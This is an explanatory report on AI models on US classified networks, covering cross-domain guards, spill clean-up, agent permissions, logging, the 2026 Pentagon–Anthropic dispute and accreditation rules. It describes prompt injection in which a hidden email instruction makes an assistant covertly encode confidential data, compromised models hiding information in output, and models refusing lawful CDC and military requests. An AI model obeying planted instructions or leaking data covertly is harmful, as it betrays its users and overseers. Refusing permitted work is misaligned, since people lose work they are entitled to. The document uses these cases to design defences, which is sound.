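A guard is a system between two networks at different classification levels that decides whether each item may cross. Bell–LaPadula permits data to move upwards, for example from an unclassified network to a Secret one. The danger is that this data may contain malicious content, including text with hidden instructions for an AI model. Some guards use hardware that can physically transmit in only one direction.

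Moving data to a lower classification level requires an exception to the rule against writing down, which is justified only if the guard checking the data is dependable. Guards can check fixed formats well. A message with a ship count from 0 to 63 and one of eight status codes can carry at most 9 bits of information, so even a compromised model could hide very little in it. Free text is harder to check because a 200-word paragraph can carry thousands of bits and a secret can be reworded to avoid a keyword filter, for example by replacing "submarine" with "the boat that dives".

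Human reviewers can miss confidential data hidden in a model's output. Bhatt and colleagues describe an attack in which an outsider's email contains hidden instructions, and the victim's assistant encodes confidential data in an innocent-looking reply. The attack can succeed even when a person reads both messages. When prose is needed on a lower-classification network, it is safer to have the model write it there from files that already belong on that network.

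Data exchanges between networks are about to become more common. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, ordered "joint AI data and model exchanges, accessible across multiple enclaves" for missions that agencies share. An enclave is a separate part of a network with its own security rules. The Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy and the director of the National Security Agency had 120 days, until 3 October, to start the exchanges.

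Sharing models could save agencies from building the same one several times, and a model trained on public data can move up to any network once it has passed security checks. But a model trained on Top Secret files cannot safely move to a Secret network, because no guard can inspect billions of weights for classified text. The exchanges therefore need a record of the labels on each model's training data. The public text of NSPM-11 does not require one, although its classified annex might.

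### Cleaning up after a spill

A spill happens when classified data reaches a system that is not approved to hold it, such as when an analyst pastes a Secret paragraph into an unclassified chatbot. NSPM-11 includes "spillage" in its definition of AI incident response, which runs from preparation and detection to recovery. On an ordinary computer, staff isolate the machine, find the copies, and delete them or destroy the disk, but an AI system can hold the data in more places.

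| Where the data is | What clean-up requires |
|---|---|
| File store | Deleting the file and its backups |
| Search index | Deleting the stored passages and the numerical versions used for matching |
| Saved chats, cached answers and agents' notes | Finding and deleting everything derived from the file |
| Model weights | Going back to a version from before the spill, or handling the model at the higher level |

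If a model has only read the spilled paragraph, its weights have not changed, and staff can deal with the spill by deleting records. If the model has been trained on the paragraph, there is no single place to delete it from. This is a strong practical reason to prefer filtered search to training. Some techniques try to make a model "unlearn" data, but a test can show only that certain attempts to recover the data failed.

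An agent may keep a note such as "submarine due Tuesday" in its memory long after the report it came from has gone, and such notes are easy to overlook. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) proposes recording which database tables and columns each stored result came from, and giving the result their sensitivity. The system treats any result without this record as maximally sensitive. If the label on a source table or column changes, the system updates the result's label the next time somebody requests the result.

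The proposal includes a proof that, if the records are complete, no department receives results from columns it is not allowed to access. Complete records are a realistic assumption for database queries, which name their tables and columns, but much less realistic for a paragraph that a language model has written from twenty reports.

### Whose clearance an agent uses

An agent that serves a whole agency may run under its own account, with access to everything any of its users might need. When the analyst with Secret clearance asks about the port, the agent's tools can fetch the Top Secret report, because the database checks the agent's rights instead of the analyst's. Arceo and Narsing list this among the main ways such systems leak.

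The agent should instead act with the rights of the person it is working for, and only those the task needs. If the answer will go to somebody else, that person's rights count too. Bhatt and colleagues would require every participant to have access to all the content in use, so that

files the agent may read = files the analyst may read ∩ files the recipient may read ∩ files the task needs

An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who asks for a draft to a Secret colleague would then get one written from Secret files.

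Each tool could check these rights itself, but somebody would eventually forget a check. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) calculates that n tools working with m tables create up to n × m places where a check could be missed. With 20 tools and 50 tables there are 1,000, and a missing check leaks data without producing an error message. The paper proposes putting the rule in the database, below the tools, and giving the agent's account access only to restricted views of the data, so that a faulty tool gets no data. This requires changing a working database, which needs approval and testing.

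An agent that reads only what it is permitted to read can still send that material to the wrong place. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) adds a label that rises with the sensitivity of what the agent reads and restricts its later tool calls. An agent that has read only public news could post to an unclassified calendar. After it opens a Secret report, the software would block the calendar but leave the Secret network's email available. To use the calendar again, the agent would have to start a new session with an empty memory.

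Some US systems avoid these problems by giving the model few tools. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official who said that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, had no connection to the official's inbox and no interface for other programs. The official also could not build agents on it, although the War Department had reported hundreds of thousands of them in May. Access may vary between users, or the official and the department may mean different things by "agent". The official complained that a task that took 20 minutes at home took four hours on government systems, so pressure to connect more tools is likely to grow.

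### What the logs record

Arceo and Narsing keep the log on the server, where a user's software cannot switch it off. For the port query, a useful log would record the analyst, the agent, the model version, the files the search returned and their labels, every refusal and tool call, and where the answer was sent. Investigators could then trace a spill, or notice that one account had asked about the same harbour 300 times.

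A log of questions and answers is sensitive because it shows what an agency is interested in and may quote classified information. It needs the same label as the most highly classified material it contains, and the AI model should have no access to it. Keeping a log also conflicts with the practice of deleting questions and answers after each session. An agency can do both by deleting the session from the model's working memory and keeping a sealed copy for investigators, but it must then clean that copy too after a spill.

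## Who holds the controls, the government or the AI company

The companies whose language models run on the Pentagon's classified networks can restrict how customers use them. In 2026 two such restrictions led to a break between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Two courts have since ruled on the dispute, one for each side.

### What a company can control

A company has five main levers over a model that a government uses.

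| Lever | Effect when somebody makes a request | What remains when the government runs its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | None on the software | The terms still bind the government, but the company cannot see a breach |
| Trained refusals | The model may decline | The refusals stay until further training removes them |
| Filters on a hosted service | Separate software can block the request | Nothing, unless the government runs the filters too |
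| Cloud-only supply | None while the connection is open | Nothing, because the copy needs no connection to the company |
| Control of updates | None | The company can withhold new versions, but the old one keeps working |

Only the filter is an execution-level control. A trained refusal acts at the same moment, but from inside the model.

Anthropic kept very few of these controls on Pentagon systems, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has only a monitor that scores each prompt for risk. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic has no access to the scores.

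Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The court called these prohibitions purely contractual, because Anthropic could neither enforce them with software nor see how the Pentagon used the model. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak or a news report.

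A deployed Claude model is static. Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down, and can change its behaviour only by training a new model to replace it. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before anyone uses it in operations.

Supplying a model only through the cloud can restrict its use in weapons more than the table suggests. A loitering munition that has to work through jamming cannot depend on a model in a distant data centre, so a company that refuses to put its model on board keeps the model out of the final attack. The model could still choose the target before launch.

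### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The Pentagon at first accepted Anthropic's restrictions. While they were in force, it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

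An Anthropic executive then added to the distrust by asking a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identify it as the operation of 3 January that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's technology, wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

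On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of sensitive government systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

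Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including activity unrelated to defence.

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

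### Two rulings under two laws

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March.

The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August the California district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a hearing beforehand, and had not shown that the company met the legal definition. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its main remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

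The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. On 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court upheld the second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that no bad motive is necessary because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

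Bot Mutiny also reports the majority's response to evidence that Anthropic cannot access a deployed model. The judges reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use models "trapped in amber". They rejected the free-speech claim because they found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

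Judge Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should also require deception or subversion because it appears in the statute beside words such as "sabotage", and that an open contractual restriction involves neither.

Control of updates does give a company real influence, as the majority says, but every AI developer shapes its models through training, so this reasoning would let the Pentagon designate almost any of them. Anthropic makes a similar complaint in its petition for a rehearing by the full court, filed on 13 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a different kind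 of threat.

The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) considered a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law stands until the full court reverses the ruling in this case, whatever happens to the other designation.

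### The suppliers that replaced Claude

The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. Michael told reporters that by 10 September it had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models, and that he expected to finish that month. The 180 days had already run out. Vincent quotes him as saying that users of the Maven targeting system liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Michael led the government's side of the dispute, so his comparison is not neutral.

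The break was also incomplete. In April, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos, Anthropic's cybersecurity model, according to news reports cited by the California district court.

Hegseth's January order applies to OpenAI, Google and xAI, so the important differences between their terms are in what each adds to "any lawful use". Hegseth told Amodei in February that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon.

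OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that The Information later published, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". His company competes with OpenAI and had just lost the Pentagon's business. Whether he was right depends on who operates the layer, whether it can block a request, and who may change it. If OpenAI operates it and can block requests, it is an execution-level control, but it gives a company the veto Hegseth rejected. If the Pentagon operates it, the layer can still catch mistakes, but it restrains the Pentagon only as much as the Pentagon chooses.

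Comparing the contracts in detail requires the documents themselves, which can be hard to get. The Intercept sued to obtain records of the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

### NSPM-11 on company control

The White House memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, turned the Pentagon's position into policy for all national security agencies. Under section 2(c) they must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary is able to do any of these things to an AI system on which personnel depend for their missions:

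- prevent its use
- disable or degrade it
- materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval

The rule covers what a company is able to do, whatever it intends. A remote off switch would break the rule even if the company promised never to use the switch. A hosted service the company can suspend or a filter only the company controls would also break it. Updates are acceptable if the government knows about them and approves.

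Trained refusals are harder to classify because a refusal built into the weights can prevent a particular use, but the company no longer controls it after delivery. Contract terms are also hard to classify, because a clause cannot stop software from running but a company could ask a court to enforce it. The static copies of Claude on Pentagon systems seem to have met the technical part of the rule before it was written.

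Section 3(b) enforces the policy by requiring agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with section 2. The rule also covers subcontractors. An agency can end a contract for default, meaning the supplier failed to meet its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no fault.

Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to one year for purposes such as urgent operations, testing or sharing intelligence about threats. They must report each exception in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The memorandum does not define a "pattern of conduct", so a supplier cannot tell how many refusals would count as one. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the memorandum's principles into contract requirements, according to its client note *National Security Memorandum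 Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

Section 2 also prohibits unlawful surveillance by the agencies themselves. An agency can drop a company for violating the policy, but a company that catches an agency violating it cannot sue under the memorandum, which creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

### The government's argument

The government's case has four steps:

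1. Commanders must be certain that a system will work when a mission depends on it.
2. A supplier that reserves control over lawful uses makes this uncertain.
3. Elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide how the military operates within the law.
4. A supplier must therefore accept every lawful use or give up the work.

Nobody in the dispute contests the need for reliable systems. The second step of the argument is weaker as Michael put it. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", but the evidence that the company has no technical means to do so went unrebutted in California.

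His better example came from a meeting in December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions. A commander with 50 seconds until missiles hit the ship would not have time to call. The software would still run without the call, but the commander would have to break the contract to defend the crew.

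Amodei accepts the third step. He wrote in February that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The disagreement is about whether a company makes a military decision when it declines to sell its product for a particular purpose. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, sides with the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), but he grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

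Together these steps justify buying a different model, but not labelling the first supplier a security risk, which requires evidence that its product or conduct is dangerous. Anthropic's lawyer argued in May that the government could simply choose not to buy Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

### The company's argument

Anthropic's case also has four steps:

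1. The developer knows how its model behaves, including where it fails.
2. Claude is not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake can be grave.
3. Existing law does not anticipate the surveillance of Americans that AI makes possible.
4. The company should therefore keep both uses off limits.

The first step is only partly true. Anthropic has seen Claude fail in many settings, but it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and its only part in the Pentagon's evaluations is responding to feedback. The Pentagon knows its missions and has its own test results. Each side has information the other lacks, so they have a reason to share test results before deciding on a use.

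If unreliability is the reason for the limit on autonomous weapons, the limit should end when the model becomes reliable enough. A contract could tie the limit to a test, such as a maximum rate of false identifications under jamming. The government and the company could then argue about the figure without either giving up its view of who should hold the controls.

The surveillance limit is different, because a better model makes the problem worse. Amodei's main objection was to a gap in the law, though he also raised one technical concern, that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. A company's knowledge of its model gives it no special authority to fill a gap in the law. Like any supplier, Anthropic can still decline to take part.

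### A lawful order refused

In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. In a war, a similar delay could lead to deaths. For example, an officer might need a plan within the hour for a lawful strike on an enemy radar, and the model might refuse because the request resembles one for help with violence.

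This case strongly supports the government's first step but not its remedy. An "any lawful use" clause would not produce the plan, because the refusal comes from the model's weights, and a company can sign the clause and still deliver a model that refuses. Anthropic's contract terms would not have caused the refusal either, because they do not affect the software.

Testing the model on such requests before deployment and keeping a second model ready would help more. Michael has called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, and NSPM-11 orders agencies to bring in models from several suppliers. If the officer can switch to another model, one company's limits do less harm, and there is less reason to demand the same clause from every company.

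### An unlawful order obeyed

Suppose an official without legal authority asks a model on a classified network to identify everyone at a protest and summarise their private messages. Both kinds of contract forbid this but would not stop a model that obeyed, and Anthropic would not find out because it cannot see the prompts.

Training the model to refuse might stop the official. But the model cannot check whether a judge has issued a warrant, so a refusal strict enough to block this official might also block an investigator who has one. The company's two contractual limits therefore offer much less protection than one would expect from the public argument over them, and a promise of lawful use offers no more protection than those limits do.

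The contracts differ on lawful orders that lawmakers did not foresee. For example, an agency could buy location records on the open market and have a model combine them into movement histories of millions of Americans. If no law forbids this, "any lawful use" allows it but Anthropic's terms do not. The government can fairly reply that Congress should close such gaps. Until Congress does, the government's own lawyers first decide what is lawful, often in secret, and a supplier's refusal is one of the few possible objections from outside the government.

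### What replaces a company's safeguard

Officials mostly answer that the law and the chain of command already provide these controls. Trump contrasted Anthropic's terms of service with the Constitution, and the D.C. Circuit majority held that weighing the risks of new technology is part of the secretary's job. NSPM-11 relies on accountable commanders, mandatory testing and a governance policy with reporting requirements. Tests can replace a company's judgment about whether a model is reliable enough, but they do not restrict what officials use a reliable model for.

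EPIC objects that the memorandum directs agencies to adapt both their policies and their contracts to faster deployment. Judge Henderson worried that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". If she is right, excluding one company also discourages the others from offering their own safeguards. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

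The official answers contain rules, tests and ways to hold people responsible afterwards, but no mechanism that would block the request about the protesters. The government could build one without giving any company a veto. The agency's own software could block any request to search for Americans in bulk until a named official enters the legal authority for it, and the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, could read the log. Claude Gov's monitor already scored prompts for risk, so part of the technology exists. An agency determined to break the law could switch this software off, but the log could record who gave the order.

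## Authority to operate on classified networks

A government office may not run an AI model on a classified network, whoever supplies it, until a senior official accepts the security risk in writing. This approval is called an authority to operate (ATO). The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its systems. Agency heads delegate this decision to authorising officials, who follow the Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency.

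An ATO covers a particular combination of people, procedures and technology that serves one mission, so a second office that wants the same model for a different mission currently needs its own ATO. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that programme managers and companies often wrongly assume that one office's approval of a product lets every office use it.

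### The seven steps

| Step | Who does the work | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Agency leaders and the chief information officer | Risk policy, roles and a list of shared controls |
| Categorise | The system's owner and the owners of its data | A rating of the harm a security failure would do |
| Select | The system's owner and security engineers | A security plan that lists the controls |
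| Implement | Engineers, contractors and providers of shared services | Working controls and evidence of them |
| Assess | Assessors | A report on the controls and a plan to fix weaknesses |
| Authorise | The authorising official | A signed decision |
| Monitor | The system's owner, assessors and security staff | Updated reports for as long as the system runs |

Suppose that a naval intelligence office wants an AI assistant that answers questions from Secret reports about foreign ports.

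The office first has to find an authorising official whose authority covers the assistant. No central directory lists these officials, and the Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen, each responsible for a different area. Carroll describes "authorizing official shopping", in which programmes look for any official willing to take them on and have a reason to prefer those who seem to demand less.

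The office then rates the harm from a leak, from tampering and from an outage as low, moderate or high. A leak of the port reports might rate high, while an outage might rate only moderate because analysts could still read the reports themselves.

The ratings determine which controls a system needs. NIST's catalogue has over 1,000, such as encrypting stored files and logging each user's activity, and most military and intelligence systems need several hundred. Engineers put the controls in place and upload evidence, such as automatic scan results and written descriptions of procedures.

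Assessors check whether the controls work as the plan describes, but the quality of these checks varies widely. Carroll found that methods ranged from a phone call to a physical audit, and that some assessors asked for hardware documents that make no sense for a cloud service. She expects AI to increase this variation, because few people who know the paperwork can also examine a model's training data.

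The authorising official receives the security plan, the assessment report and a list of unresolved weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The official can approve the system, approve it with conditions, allow only a limited test, or refuse. Contractors may carry out the assessment, but only a government official may accept the remaining risk, which may include known flaws. The official accepts that risk by signing the decision, which sets the conditions and expiry date and can name events that trigger a review.

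An ATO can last up to three years, but a programme with only one year of funding may get a one-year approval. Since 2014, staff have been formally required to monitor every control while the approval lasts, but Carroll found that programmes rarely achieve this and that officials mostly look at a system again when its approval expires.

### Extra rules for classified systems

The port assistant is a national security system, so it is also subject to Instruction 1253 from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets security rules for these systems across the government. Civilian agencies apply the highest of a system's three ratings to the whole system, whereas Instruction 1253 keeps the ratings separate, giving 27 possible combinations (3 × 3 × 3). The assistant can therefore have the strictest controls against leaks without the most expensive protection against outages.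 Sets of additional controls, called overlays, cover special cases such as classified information.

Intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 503, which builds on the same NIST controls but has its own chain of authorising officials. Reports based on intercepted communications are usually Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), which has extra protection because it could expose an intelligence source or method. If the office adds such reports, the assistant needs a second ATO from an intelligence official, because a military official normally cannot accept that risk for the intelligence agencies. A few officials can authorise for both. Carroll expects double approvals to become more common as military systems use more raw intelligence.

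The Pentagon's impact levels apply to cloud services. Levels 4 and 5 both cover sensitive unclassified data, and national security systems belong at Level 5. Commanders tend to see their own systems as critical, and some guidance lets them make that designation. Many programmes choose Level 5 as a precaution because moving up midway is more disruptive than starting there. The port assistant needs Level 6 because its reports are Secret. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) can grant a cloud service a provisional authorisation at one of these levels, but the office still needs an authority to operate (ATO) for what it builds on the service.

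A platform that the government has already approved can supply more than 80% of the controls for an application designed to run on it, so the office doesn't have to build every control itself. If the assistant needs 400 controls, it could inherit at least 320, leaving the office to demonstrate at most 80. Those would include the ones particular to the assistant, such as the access rules for its search. Inheritance saves a lot of work, but a fault in the platform's login system would affect every application that relies on it.

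*Reciprocity* means that one authorising official accepts another's assessment instead of ordering a new one. The receiving official still decides whether the risk is acceptable for their own mission. According to Carroll, reciprocity often fails because officials want different controls and paperwork, programmes cannot search for existing approvals, and officials have little incentive to rely on a colleague's work. Many programmes give up and start again, uploading the old evidence by hand.

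### A model's route to a Secret network

To make a commercially released model available on a Secret network, a cloud provider first has to install it in its separate region for Secret data, within the limits of that region's authorisation. The naval office then connects the model to its reports and takes the whole assistant through the seven steps.

Carroll searched public and internal government records for baseline figures on how long authorisation normally takes and found none, either for the whole process or for individual steps. Programme managers start counting when they sign a contract, and authorising officials start when they receive a complete file, so their figures are not comparable.

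The best numbers in her study come from a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, some of which took up to 36 months. Waits for logins or portal access delayed more than half of them. At least one programme of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, encountered an official with a backlog of more than a year. These projects were not all AI systems, and one firm's clients may not be typical, but the causes of delay would apply equally to the port assistant.

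Other offices report approvals in 90 days or even one day. According to Carroll, nearly all such claims concern programmes that already have an approved platform, automated checks and an official who knows the programme. The same model could therefore take anywhere from days to years to reach an office, depending on what that office already has in place.

The Pentagon took about six months to move most of its classified work from Claude to other models, although some of the new suppliers already had contracts. The department can therefore change models within months when the secretary insists.

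Even a fast approval can take long enough for a model to become outdated. If approval takes twelve months and the company releases a new version every three, the naval office starts work with a model that is four versions behind the latest. In NSPM-11, the White House told agencies to update their procurement processes by 3 October to close this gap between public and government tools. Faster procurement will only partly help, because the office still needs an ATO after signing the contract.

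### A new model a month later

A supplier might replace the assistant's model a month after the assistant gets its ATO. Staff must document any "significant" change and may have to send it back to the authorising official. NIST's guide to the framework defines a significant change as one likely to have a substantive effect on the system's security or privacy, such as an upgraded application, a change to network ports or a change in how the system processes information.

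Carroll points out that the term leaves a lot of room for interpretation. A programme manager can install an update and defend the choice afterwards, or delay it for months while users go without the fix. The table applies NIST's examples to the port assistant. Its judgments are estimates, and another official could reasonably disagree.

| Change | Does it reopen the approval? | Effect on the answers |
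|---|---|---|
| New weights from the same supplier | Unclear; an official could call it a routine update | Possibly large |
| New standing instructions for the model | Probably not | Possibly large |
| A new network port | Probably | None |
| The ability to send email | Probably, because data has a new way out | Small |
| Fine-tuning on the Secret reports | Probably, because the system processes data differently | Possibly large |
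| Adding SCI reports | Yes, and it requires an intelligence ATO | Better informed |
| Using the assistant to propose targets | It should, because an ATO covers one mission | None, but mistakes cost more |

Replacing a model's weights can pass as a routine change even if it alters every answer, while opening a port, which may not affect the answers at all, can reopen the approval. This makes some sense for a security review because an attacker can use a port, but new weights also matter for security. The new model may be easier to manipulate with instructions hidden in a document, or more likely to work around a restriction.

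Sending every new model through all seven steps would not work either, because a three-month review could never keep up with monthly releases. It would be better for the authorising official to require a short review whenever the model's weights change. The office would repeat the manipulation attacks on the new model, confirm that its access rights had not changed, and keep the old model ready in case the new one failed. This security review would not establish whether earlier tests of the model's accuracy still hold.

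A change of mission is the easiest change to overlook. If an officer starts asking the port assistant which ships to attack, the software, users and data may all stay the same, so automatic checks will not detect the change. A person has to recognise that the mission is no longer the one that was approved.

### Continuous authorisation

Continuous authorisation is meant to handle frequent software updates. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, introduced it in 2018. Its authorising official approved the *pipeline*, the automated process that builds, tests and releases software, so that any update that passed the pipeline's checks could be released without a new decision. In 2024 the Pentagon set department-wide criteria, which require continuous monitoring, active cyber defence and security checks throughout development.

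For ordinary software, this is a clear improvement. Suppose a programmer fixes a flaw in the assistant's login page. The pipeline scans the new code for known weaknesses, runs the tests and releases the fix the same day. Under a conventional ATO, the flaw might stay open while the fix waited for a review.

A model is harder to check in this way. The pipeline can confirm that the weights file came from the supplier and that nobody altered it on the way, but no scanner can find a harmful tendency by reading billions of numbers. The pipeline would also need to test the model's behaviour and block any release that scores below a set threshold. Without these tests, continuous authorisation would let a new model through with little evidence of how it behaves.

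Continuous authorisation also doesn't make the first ATO easier to get, as Carroll notes. It helps offices that have already been through the process.

### The 2025 construct

In 2025 Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, said she was "blowing up the RMF", the Risk Management Framework. That September the Department of War announced a replacement, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. The department criticised the old framework for relying on static checklists and manual work, and promised automation and constant monitoring instead.

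The construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. The DoD CIO's chart, *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, matches them to the old steps. Design covers prepare, categorise and select, and the other four phases correspond to implement, assess, authorise and monitor, in that order. The authorising official's decision therefore remains, as part of the onboarding phase.

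Other documents confirm that the old framework is still in use. The *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (CSIAC, 2025), from a Pentagon information centre, still listed the framework's governing instruction in November 2025. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reports that a cyber testing manual that took effect in February 2026 requires programmes to obtain decisions under the framework. So far the construct looks more like a faster way to carry out the framework than a replacement for it.

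The main practical addition is live monitoring. Systems send data to a central service, and a watch officer can disconnect any that become too risky. This could stop a compromised port assistant from leaking more files, but it would not block an individual bad answer.

Carroll thinks the construct will help cloud applications most and doubts that it will do much for drones and other front-line systems. She also finds that it does little about the search for an official or the hidden requirements, where first-time suppliers lose the most time.

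### New rules in 2026

Section 1521 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to set deadlines for ATO decisions, let programmes appeal against delays, explain delays in writing and report to Congress. Before then, officials could face consequences for approving a system that was later breached, but not for delaying a good one. The section does not cover the intelligence agencies, so the port assistant's SCI approval could still wait without a deadline.

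The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, requires all software on Pentagon networks to have machine-readable evidence of its components, how it was built and its security. Approved platforms must produce and share this evidence, and authorising officials "will accept this standard evidence to grant reciprocity". The evidence must include any remaining weaknesses, so that the receiving official can see which ones the first official accepted.

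The instruction's section on AI mainly covers programmers' use of AI to write code. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) highlights its rule that such code counts as "unverified input". A person must approve AI-generated changes to functions that matter for security or safety, and teams must record which models and versions they used.

One paragraph goes further and requires the responsible office to set measurable performance benchmarks for "each AI-enabled capability", check them before deployment and monitor them during use. Read literally, this covers the port assistant. But the paragraph appears under the heading "AI in software development", so an office could argue that it applies only to programming tools. It also sets no minimum score and doesn't require a new ATO when performance drops.

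Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer who approved the instruction, has since left the Pentagon, replacing Sean Cairncross as White House cyber director in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*). Her successor will have to get dozens of authorising officials to change their habits.

The rules for classified systems may change too. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), dated 12 June, re-established the CNSS and gave it power to issue directives that every owner of a national security system must follow. NIST's standards are now the minimum unless the committee decides otherwise. The committee had 90 days to review all its existing policies, which include Instruction 1253, and another 90 to withdraw or align any that need it. If the committee takes the full 180 days, the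 second period ends on 9 December 2026.

### Security risk and sound answers

An ATO is a decision about security, but the port assistant can fail badly without a security failure. For example, it could report five frigates when the Secret reports show four, even though every control worked: the analyst had the right clearance, the search fetched only permitted files, nobody had tampered with them and the service was running.

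In security, "integrity" means that nobody has altered data or software without permission. An unaltered model can meet this definition and still report a fifth frigate that does not exist, so the term can hide such errors.

An ATO does not establish whether a particular request is lawful. An official who uses an approved model to compile files on protesters may have a valid login and access to all the data, even if the request is unlawful.

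Security and soundness sometimes overlap. If an enemy plants a document with hidden instructions that make the assistant report five frigates, the wrong answer is also a security failure, and the controls should address it. An authorising official could also make accuracy a condition of approval, but these officials are poorly placed to judge whether an intelligence summary is sound. FISMA makes them answerable for preventing breaches, and Carroll found that many lack deep knowledge of the systems they approve. It would be better for the head of the office that relies on the assistant to sign separately for its accuracy, with test results attached.

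### AI-specific controls

NIST began adapting its catalogue to AI in August 2025 by proposing overlays for five cases: generative AI assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. For the port assistant, an overlay could turn a general rule about limiting access into specific limits on who can replace the weights and which tools the model can use. It could also require checks on where the model and its training data came from.

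These additions are valuable because they would at least tell an assessor who has never examined a language model what to look for. But the overlays are meant to protect the system and its information. They do not set an acceptable rate of fabricated output, such as reports of nonexistent frigates, or determine which questions an official may lawfully ask. It is also unclear whether NSPM-12 makes the overlays compulsory, because it refers to NIST "standards" and an overlay may count only as guidance.

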